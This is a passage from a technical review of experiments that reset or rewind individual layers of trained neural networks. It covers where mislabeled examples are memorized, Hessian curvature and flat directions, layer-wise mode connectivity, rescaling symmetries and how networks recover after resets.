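where $y_\alpha(x)$ is 1 if image $x$ has the label $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise, $\phi_\beta(x)$ is the value of the feature, $\bar{\phi}_\beta$ is its average over all images, and the angle brackets stand for an average over the training set. Pictures that really show cats share features, so their deviations from the average add up. Pictures with a random "cat" label deviate in different directions and mostly cancel. CIFAR100 has 500 training images per class, so about 250 images receive each label at random. Their average deviation is typically only $1/\sqrt{250}$, or about 6 percent, of a single image's deviation. An early checkpoint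 therefore contains mostly what the network learned from correct labels.

The researchers also found that after memorization, the early and middle layers still grouped mislabeled images by their true class. Groups based on the assigned labels appeared only in the last few layers.

They then rewound one layer of the finished network at a time. Rewinding the last convolutional layer to a suitable earlier checkpoint restored test accuracy to more than 90 percent of the best that early stopping could reach. For example, if early stopping could reach 40 percent accuracy, the rewound network would reach more than 36 percent. Rewinding an early layer gave no such benefit. Trends were similar in ResNet-18 and in AlexNet, an older convolutional network. For the last layer tested in ResNet-18, test accuracy was highest at checkpoint 0, which removes all of that layer's training.

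These results also give a reason to doubt Chatterji and colleagues' conjecture that moving modules towards their starting values and adding noise almost never improves test error. Stephenson and colleagues did not test this directly, because they moved one layer at a time and added no noise, but undoing training in a layer improved their networks.

### A different measure, a different answer

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* reaches the opposite conclusion, that memorization generally does not happen in the final layers. The researchers changed 10 percent of the labels in CIFAR10, MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and trained three kinds of network for 50 epochs. They then rewound one layer or group of layers at a time and scored the mislabeled training examples separately.

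Rewinding the final layers had little effect on the network's predictions for mislabeled examples. On CIFAR10, the network gave the wrong labels it had been taught for fewer than 20 percent of these examples until epoch 30. Yet individual layers of the fully trained network could be rewound to a checkpoint from before epoch 30, and the network still gave the memorized labels.

Some layers were critical for those answers, but which ones depended on the architecture and the task. In ResNet-50, the third stage mattered most on CIFAR10 and the fourth on MNIST. The same layers were also critical for correctly labeled examples.

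In a second experiment, the researchers reset a layer to its starting values, froze all the others and retrained the reset layer on correctly labeled examples only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the memorized wrong answers. Since the retraining included no mislabeled examples, the other layers must have contained enough information to produce those answers.

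| | Stephenson and colleagues | *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | VGG16, AlexNet, ResNet-18 | ResNet-9, ResNet-50, small vision transformer |
| Labels changed | half, in the main experiments | 10 percent, in the main experiments |
| Training | up to 1,000 epochs | 50 epochs |
| Main measure after rewinding | accuracy on test images | accuracy on mislabeled training images |
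| Effect of rewinding a late layer | large gain | little change |

### Do the two studies conflict?

Both sets of measurements can be right, because a network can classify new images better while still remembering the wrong labels it was trained on. Suppose a late layer raises the scores for memorized labels. A mislabeled training image scores 4 for its true class and 10 for its assigned label, while a similar test image scores 4 for its true class and 5 for the same wrong label. If rewinding the layer halves the scores for the wrong label, they fall to 5 and 2.5. The network still gives the memorized label for the training image, but it now classifies the test image correctly.

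One observation by Stephenson and colleagues fits this explanation. Judged by accuracy on the training set, the later layers settled sooner than the early ones, so a late layer could be rewound further back in training before the network stopped fitting the training labels. The two groups also used different architectures, lengths of training and amounts of label noise, any of which could contribute to the difference.

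The studies conflict over where memorization happens, and neither rewinding experiment resolves the conflict. Stephenson and colleagues predict in their abstract that rewinding the final few layers restores generalization, but they rewound one layer at a time and left the three fully connected layers at the end of VGG16 unchanged. Those layers might hold part of the memorized information, which might have no effect when the layer below sends them different signals.

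In the other study, the final layers might duplicate information held in earlier layers. The network would then keep its memorized answers if either copy was lost. A more direct test would be to rewind several late layers together and measure both test accuracy and accuracy on mislabeled examples.

### From a critical layer to a storage place

A layer can be critical without storing what the network loses when that layer is reset. Suppose a network's first layer detects edges and its fifth layer stores the link between one image and its wrong label. Resetting the first layer changes the signals that reach the fifth, so the network loses the memorized answer even though the fifth layer's weights are unchanged.

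Comparing memorized and ordinary examples helps to detect this. If resetting a layer damages the answers to both equally, the layer probably does general processing that all answers depend on. If it damages mainly the memorized answers, there is stronger evidence that the layer stores them, although it could still be passing on information that only those examples need. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* found that the same layers were critical for both groups, which is a reason not to treat those layers as dedicated storage for wrong labels.

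The retraining experiment can also show that a critical layer is not the only place where the network stores memorized answers. If those answers return after the layer is retrained on correct labels alone, the layer was passing on information held elsewhere in the network. If they don't return, the result is inconclusive, as the researchers point out, because retraining can find new weights that suit the correct labels but not the memorized ones. When one layer of a network trained on MNIST was retrained, accuracy on mislabeled examples rose above 70 percent but ended below 10 percent. The peak shows that the other layers could support most of the memorized answers. Despite their warning, the researchers write in their appendix that the fourth and fifth layers were important for memorizing mislabeled examples.

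Layers that compensate for each other can each be robust to resetting, and so look as though they store nothing. Retraining does not solve this problem, because it shows only that the other layers are sufficient.

The researchers also searched for memorization in smaller parts of the network. They switched off the most important units (single neurons, or whole channels in convolutional layers) one by one until the network changed its answer for a given example. This took 5.1 units on average for mislabeled examples and 15.7 for correctly labeled ones, so memorized answers seem to have less redundancy than ordinary ones. In both groups, the units were spread over several layers in a similar way. But a unit can be essential without storing the answer, so the test does not identify where the network stores it.

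To avoid the inference altogether, the researchers chose the storage place before training. In their method, example-tied dropout, some units are always active, and each training example also has a few units that switch on only when it appears. The network can then learn features common to many examples in the first group and memorize individual examples in the second. Switching off the second group in a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR10 had these effects:

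| Examples | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled training examples | 99.3% | 3.1% |
| Correctly labeled training examples | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| Test images | 79.3% | 82.7% |

Many of the examples treated as correctly labeled that the network no longer classified correctly were unusual, ambiguous or mislabeled in the original dataset, so it had probably memorized those too. The experiment shows that training can confine memorization to chosen units, but not that memorization is confined this way in an ordinary network. With standard dropout at a comparable level, the network still gave the memorized answer for 99.5 percent of mislabeled examples. Rewinding a single layer of an ordinary network is therefore an unreliable way to make the network forget particular examples, even if test accuracy improves.

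## Flat directions and fragile directions in a trained solution

Resetting a layer moves a trained network to another point in weight space, where the error can be measured again. The experiments suggest that the error stays low under large changes to the weights in some directions but not in others. Let $\theta$ be the vector of all the trained weights and $\delta$ a change to them. In the measurements, the error $E(\theta + \delta)$ stays close to $E(\theta)$ for at least one large $\delta$ and rises to the level of guessing for another.

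A reset measures the error at only one point, so it does not establish that the error stays flat along the robust layers and rises steeply along the critical ones. That broader claim covers every direction within a layer and every point between the trained weights and the reset ones.

### Curvature depends on direction

Close to the trained weights, the loss is approximately

$$L(\theta + \delta) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

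where $H$, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the loss. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so only the last term matters. The Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with its own curvature, the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$. If $\delta$ moves the weights a distance $c_j$ along direction $j$, the loss rises by

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j \lambda_j c_j^2.$$

Suppose the loss has a curvature of 100 along one direction and 0.001 along another. Moving 0.1 along the first raises the loss by 0.5, while moving a hundred times as far along the second raises it by only 0.05.

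Re-initializing only layer $d$ raises the loss by about $\frac{1}{2} \Delta_d^{\top} H_{dd} \Delta_d$, where $\Delta_d$ is the change that training made to the layer's weights and $H_{dd}$ is the layer's block of the Hessian. This increase depends on the curvature along only one direction, $\Delta_d$, while a layer with 512 × 512 weights has 262,144 independent directions. If the increase is small and $H_{dd}$ has no negative eigenvalues, $\Delta_d$ has only a small component along the layer's steep directions, but the layer can still have many steep directions at right angles to $\Delta_d$.

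The approximation also holds only for small changes. Zhang and colleagues point out that flatness normally refers to local changes around the trained weights, whereas re-initialization can move a layer far from those weights, though only back to its values before training.

Most reset experiments measure the error rate, which can stay the same while the loss rises, so an unchanged error rate is weaker evidence of flatness than an unchanged loss.

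### Low loss at the end and high loss on the way

A network can survive a reset even if the weights in between would ruin it. Take a network with one input and two hidden units that computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x).$$

With first-layer weights $(1, -1)$, the network returns the absolute value of $x$. With $(-1, 1)$, the two units swap roles and the network computes the same function. Halfway between, at $(0, 0)$, it returns zero for every input. A reset to $(-1, 1)$ would therefore look harmless, even though the loss rises and then falls along the straight line between the two settings.

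Linear networks, which have no ReLU or other nonlinear function, cannot have such a ridge within one layer. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) proves that a linear network's squared loss is convex along any straight line in a single layer's weights. The output depends linearly on those weights, so the loss along the line is either constant or a parabola that opens upward. If the loss is low at both ends, it is low everywhere between them.

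Real networks are nonlinear, so finding out whether a ridge exists requires measurement. Chatterji and colleagues plotted error for two single modules of a ResNet-18 along the straight line from the trained weights to the starting weights. Error rose steadily in both cases, so there was no ridge. When error rises steadily, a module with low error at its starting weights also has low error at every point along the line.

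The training path can be less smooth. In Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50s with batch normalization and weight decay, for many layers, resetting to checkpoint 0 hurts performance less than resetting to checkpoint 1, which comes later in training.

*Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022) describes earlier experiments on CIFAR10 and ImageNet that moved all the weights together in a straight line from their initial to their trained values. The loss never rose along the line, but it stayed high until close to the trained weights. Moving every layer slightly back toward its initial weights can therefore do serious harm, even in a network where some layers can be fully reset on their own.

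### Most directions are nearly flat, even before training

The number of Hessian eigenvalues near zero gives a rough count of flat directions. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Sagun et al., 2016) found that most eigenvalues were near zero and a few were much larger. The large eigenvalues depended on the data, and the group near zero depended on the architecture. As the network grew, the large eigenvalues stayed the same and the rest gathered more tightly around zero. This fits the finding that wider networks tend to have more robust layers.

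The reason is partly a matter of counting. For a network trained on $m$ examples, the Hessian splits into two parts,

$$H = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} J_i^{\top} A_i J_i + R,$$

where $J_i$ contains the rates at which the outputs for example $i$ change with each weight, $A_i$ is the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs, and $R$ comes from the curvature of the outputs themselves. The first part cannot have more nonzero eigenvalues than there are examples times outputs. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) uses this split to argue that a cluster of zero eigenvalues is to be expected in practice.

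*The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) confirmed the pattern in full-size networks, including one with 28 million weights trained on 50,000 images. With ten classes, the first part of that network's Hessian has at most 500,000 nonzero eigenvalues, so this part is exactly flat in at least 98 percent of directions. The study traced the large eigenvalues to the first part and most of the spread near zero to $R$. Some eigenvalues were still negative after hundreds of epochs, so the trained weights were not quite at a local minimum.

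Flat directions exist before training, however. A recent paper with the same main title as Sagun's, *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026), proves that in a class of small networks with random starting weights, nearly all eigenvalues are close to zero, with a probability that approaches one as the network gets wider. It attributes the pattern to symmetries. In a three-layer network without offsets in the final layer, the nonzero eigenvalues come in equal pairs. Adding the offsets breaks the symmetry and splits two of the pairs, which produces two isolated large eigenvalues. If an untrained network has as many flat directions as a trained one, their number cannot explain why training leaves some layers robust and others critical.

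The spectrum explains why random noise is a weak test. On average, the curvature along a random direction equals the mean over all directions. Suppose a layer has a million weights, with a curvature of 100 in ten directions and zero in the rest. The mean curvature is then 0.001. By the second-order formula, a random move of length 2 raises the loss by about 0.002, while a move of the same length along one of the ten curved directions raises it by 200. The change that training made to a layer is not random, because gradient descent follows directions in which the loss changes. Surviving re-initialization is therefore better evidence that a layer is robust than surviving random noise of the same length.

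### Moving a layer towards another trained network

Adilova and colleagues tested directions that lead from one trained network to another. They averaged the weights of two networks and compared the averaged network's loss with the mean loss of the two originals. If the averaged network's loss is clearly higher, there is a barrier between the two originals.

Adilova and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18s without normalization on CIFAR10. The networks in a pair differed in the order of their training images, in their starting weights, or in which images they saw. Averaging all the layers always produced a barrier, but averaging any one layer never did. When they averaged a growing group of layers, the barrier came from the middle of the network, not either end. As with joint resets, layers that tolerate a change one at a time do not all tolerate it together.

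Results for language models were less uniform. In a small 12-layer model, most single layers had no barrier. But when its first and last layers shared weights, averaging the last layer did as much harm as averaging the whole network. Pairs of smaller Pythia models also had sizable barriers at the last layer.

Averaging is milder than a reset because the trained value still makes up half of each averaged weight. When Adilova and colleagues moved ResNet-18 layers the full distance to the other network's values, the loss did rise for some layers, the same ones that Zhang and colleagues had found to be critical. Random moves of the same length did little harm. Vision transformers also tolerated random moves better than moves toward the other network. In a preliminary test with MobileNet, a small convolutional network, fewer layers were sensitive on CIFAR10 than on the harder CIFAR100. Resets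 also show fewer critical layers on easier tasks.

The convexity theorem does not explain all of this, even for linear networks. Adilova and colleagues' simplest example has two layers with one weight each, $a$ and $b$, and the loss $(1 - ab)^2$. The networks $(0.25, 4)$ and $(4, 0.25)$ both have zero loss. The table shows what happens when we replace one or both weights in the first network with the average of the two networks' weights for that layer.

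| Layers averaged | Weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (2.125, 2.125) | 12.4 |
| Second only | (0.25, 2.125) | 0.2 |
| First only | (2.125, 4) | 56.3 |

Averaging only the first layer is worse than averaging both. The theorem still holds, because it compares the loss at points on the line with the loss at its two ends. Here the far end is the hybrid $(4, 4)$, whose loss is 225. Convexity rules out a ridge between a trained layer and its replacement, but it doesn't guarantee that the replacement works.

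Two networks are often easier to connect if they share part of their training. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) notes that a well-known path between two ResNet-50s on ImageNet joined networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. The paper therefore looks for layer-by-layer paths only between networks trained from different random starts. Re-initialization has a similar advantage over re-randomization, since it resets a layer to weights that the other layers trained with.

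### Two resets of the same layer

The different effects of re-initialization and re-randomization are the hardest result to reconcile with the valley picture. In the fully connected networks trained on MNIST, most layers tolerate re-initialization, but none tolerates re-randomization. Both resets move the same layer's weights, so a robust layer does not tolerate every large change.

A layer could fail after re-randomization because of how far its weights move or because of the direction they move in. That direction is far from random, even when the new weights are random, because re-randomization subtracts the trained weights as well as adding new ones, while random noise is simply added to the trained weights. In the earlier example, where the starting weights and the new draw have length 10 and the change from training has length 2, the move is at about 44 degrees to the line from the trained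 weights to zero. A layer can therefore tolerate noise in a random direction and still fail when new random weights replace its trained ones.

Another experiment by Adilova and colleagues helps separate the effect of the noise's direction from that of its length. They trained two fully connected networks with three hidden layers on MNIST for 50 epochs and saved a checkpoint after each epoch. The 102 saved weight vectors, including the starting weights, span what they call the training space. The null space is everything at right angles to it. They then added noise from each space, over the same range of lengths, to the whole network and to single layers.

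Noise from the null space did serious harm in every layer, while noise from the training space did serious harm in the first layer, less in each later one and almost none in the last. The reset results are similar for a geometric reason. Re-initialization moves a layer from one checkpoint to another, so the change in its weights lies entirely in the training space. A new random draw lies almost entirely outside that space, because the space has at most 102 dimensions and the layer has tens of thousands of weights.

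The experiment suggests that the direction of a move matters as well as its length. In a large network, nearly all random directions lie in the null space, and random moves did little harm to the ResNet-18s and vision transformers in the same paper. The MNIST results may differ because those networks were much smaller and the noise may have been longer relative to their weights.

A more direct control would move a layer towards a new random draw, but only as far as re-initialization moves it. In the example with lengths 10, 10 and 2, that is 14 percent of the way. If the network still performed well after this shorter move but not after the full one, distance would explain much of the contrast. If it performed badly even after the shorter move, much of the contrast would be due to direction.

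### Rescaling two layers

In a ReLU network without normalization, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by $c > 0$ and dividing the next layer's weights by $c$ leaves the function unchanged. Since $c$ can grow without limit, this gives a flat path of unlimited length. Resetting a single layer can't reveal this path, because moving along it changes two layers together. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used this fact to criticize the common definitions of flatness.

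One definition measures flatness by the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. Dinh and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite for every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers, so all such minima are equally flat by this definition. Rescaling moves a small box of low-loss weights elsewhere in the region without changing the loss. If the two layers have the same number of weights, the box keeps its volume, and infinitely many copies fit in the region without overlapping. Otherwise, a suitable choice of the rescaling factor $c$ makes the box arbitrarily large.

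Another definition uses the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which rescaling can make arbitrarily large. The loss $(1 - ab)^2$ also describes a ReLU network with one hidden unit, trained on a single example with input 1 and target 1, as long as $a$ is positive. At each minimum, the eigenvalues are 0 and $2(a^2 + b^2)$. The larger is 4 at $(1, 1)$ and about 200 at $(10, 0.1)$, although the two networks give the same output for every input.

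Both weights have to change together to get from $(1, 1)$ to $(10, 0.1)$ without raising the loss. Changing $a$ alone from 1 to 10 raises the loss to 81. Joint resets revealed the opposite case, in which layers can be reset safely one at a time but not several at once.

A long move along a direction of zero curvature can still raise the loss. The flat direction at $(1, 1)$ raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount $t$, which gives a loss of $t^4$. At $t = 0.1$ the loss is only 0.0001, but at $t = 1$ it is 1, because the weights are $(2, 0)$ and the network always outputs zero. The weights with zero loss lie on a curve, and the straight line stays close to that curve only for a short distance.

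Even a critical layer can have one long flat direction. In a ReLU classifier without biases or normalization, multiplying a single layer's weights by a positive number multiplies every class score by that number. This changes the loss but not the top class, so the layer can move any distance outward along its weight vector without adding errors.

Some measures of flatness correct for rescaling. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies the curvature by the squared length of the weights. In the small example, the curvature along $a$ falls from 2 to 0.02 as $a$ rises from 1 to 10, but the curvature times $a^2$ stays at 2. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) proves that a related measure stays the same when each unit's incoming weights are scaled by their own factor. Module criticality also corrects for scale.

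A corrected measure still may not predict generalization. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that both sharp and flat solutions can generalize perfectly in synthetic tasks, and argues that sharpness reflects the complexity of the learned function. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* found paths of nearly constant loss between solutions trained with small and large batches. These solutions generalized differently but appeared to lie in the same basin, so a wider basin could not explain the difference.

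### Learning coefficients

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures flatness by how fast a volume shrinks. Around the trained weights, take a small neighborhood and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the part in which the loss rises by less than $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, and leaving out logarithmic factors,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{q},$$

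where $q$ is the local learning coefficient. Each ordinary curved direction contributes ½ to $q$, because the width of the low-loss region in that direction shrinks as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. An exactly flat direction contributes nothing. The small neighborhood is essential, since Dinh and colleagues' argument would otherwise make the volume infinite.

For the loss $(1 - ab)^2$, the coefficient is ½ rather than 1 because the parameters can move along the curve $ab = 1$ without changing the loss. The coefficient is the same at $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$, so rescaling does not affect it.

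To calculate a coefficient for a single component, such as a layer, one holds all other weights fixed. In the small example, each layer has a coefficient of ½, and the two add up to 1, twice the value for the whole network. Moving along the flat curve requires changing both layers together, so the sum overstates how tightly the loss constrains the network. Resetting one layer at a time cannot reveal rescaling for the same reason.

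A component's coefficient also describes only the region near the trained weights. A layer with many flat directions can have a low coefficient and still be critical if resetting it to its starting weights moves it along one of the few steep directions.

### Blocks that add little to the signal

A skip connection can make a block look flat in every direction. Suppose the block computes $y = x + sF(x)$, where $s$ scales $F$'s contribution. Lowering $s$ from 1 to 0.1 makes the output a tenth as sensitive to the weights in $F$. The first part of the Hessian depends on the square of that sensitivity, so it falls to a hundredth of its value in every direction within the block, if the rest of the network behaves as before.

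Such a block tolerates new weights because the network barely uses it. It differs from a block that is important to the network but works with many different weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the dominance of the skip connection may explain their robust blocks, but they report no measurements of the two signals.

A simple check would be to compare the length of $F(x)$ with the length of $x$. Another would be to delete the block. If its contribution is too small to matter, deleting it should be about as harmless as resetting it.

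### Tolerance and recovery

A network tolerates a reset if it still performs well without retraining. It recovers if further training restores its performance. By definition, a network does not tolerate the reset of a critical layer, but it might still recover quickly.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) has a definition that helps distinguish the two. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so after a disturbance. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on $(x^2 - 2)^2$. If someone overwrites the current estimate with another positive number while the program runs, it still converges to $\sqrt{2}$, as long as its steps are small enough. Negative numbers are outside the basin because the program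 would converge to $-\sqrt{2}$ from there.

A satellite is not an optimizing system in this sense, because a push puts it in a new orbit and it does not return to the old one. Flint also excludes a capped bottle of water. The water stays inside, but a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. He also excludes an ordinary network that identifies faces in images.

For a reset experiment, the target set could be all the weights that keep the error below some limit. Resetting a layer moves the network to a new point, and the researcher checks whether that point is still in the set. The layer is robust if it is and critical if it isn't. The weights then stay where the researcher put them, so the experiment doesn't test whether the network would return.

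To study how a network returns to the target set after a reset, we have to include the computer that runs the training algorithm in the system. The experiment would reset a layer, resume training and record how long the error takes to fall below the limit again. The weights don't have to return to their old values, since any point in the target set counts.

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* retrained each reset layer of a ResNet-9 for up to 20 epochs with the other layers' weights frozen, so any recovery had to come from the reset layer, apart from small adjustments to the batch normalization statistics. For most layers, retraining recovered even the memorized wrong labels. The experiment with BERT retrained the whole model instead, so other layers may have compensated for the reset one.

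The accuracy a network loses immediately after damage may not predict how well it recovers. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed a quarter of the filters from one layer in five copies of VGG-19, then continued training. For one of the two layers tested, accuracy right after the removal varied by up to 30 percentage points between copies. After one epoch, the networks were within a point of their original top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the five highest-scoring. A full reset could take longer to repair, since this experiment removed filters rather than resetting them and left three quarters of the layer trained.

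Other studies reset several layers before retraining. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) trained a network on one set of CIFAR10 classes and then on another, and the network then did badly on the first set. The researchers reset the upper stages to their weights from the end of the first task and retrained them on that task, keeping the lower stages frozen as they were after the second task. Resetting and retraining only the last few stages recovered nearly all of the lost performance. The lower stages had changed during the second task but still produced features that the upper stages could learn to use.

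Resetting layers can also be part of training. *The Impact of Reinitialization on Generalization in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) proposes a method that does this in stages, moving from the bottom of the network to the top. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* describes each stage as resetting everything above a given block, rescaling the weights of the blocks below to their initial norm, inserting a normalization layer and training again. The 2021 study compared methods of this kind in more than 2,000 experiments and reports that its own method improved generalization the most. A network can evidently recover with further training after most of its upper layers are reset, but because the method resets many layers at once, it cannot show how quickly a single layer would recover.
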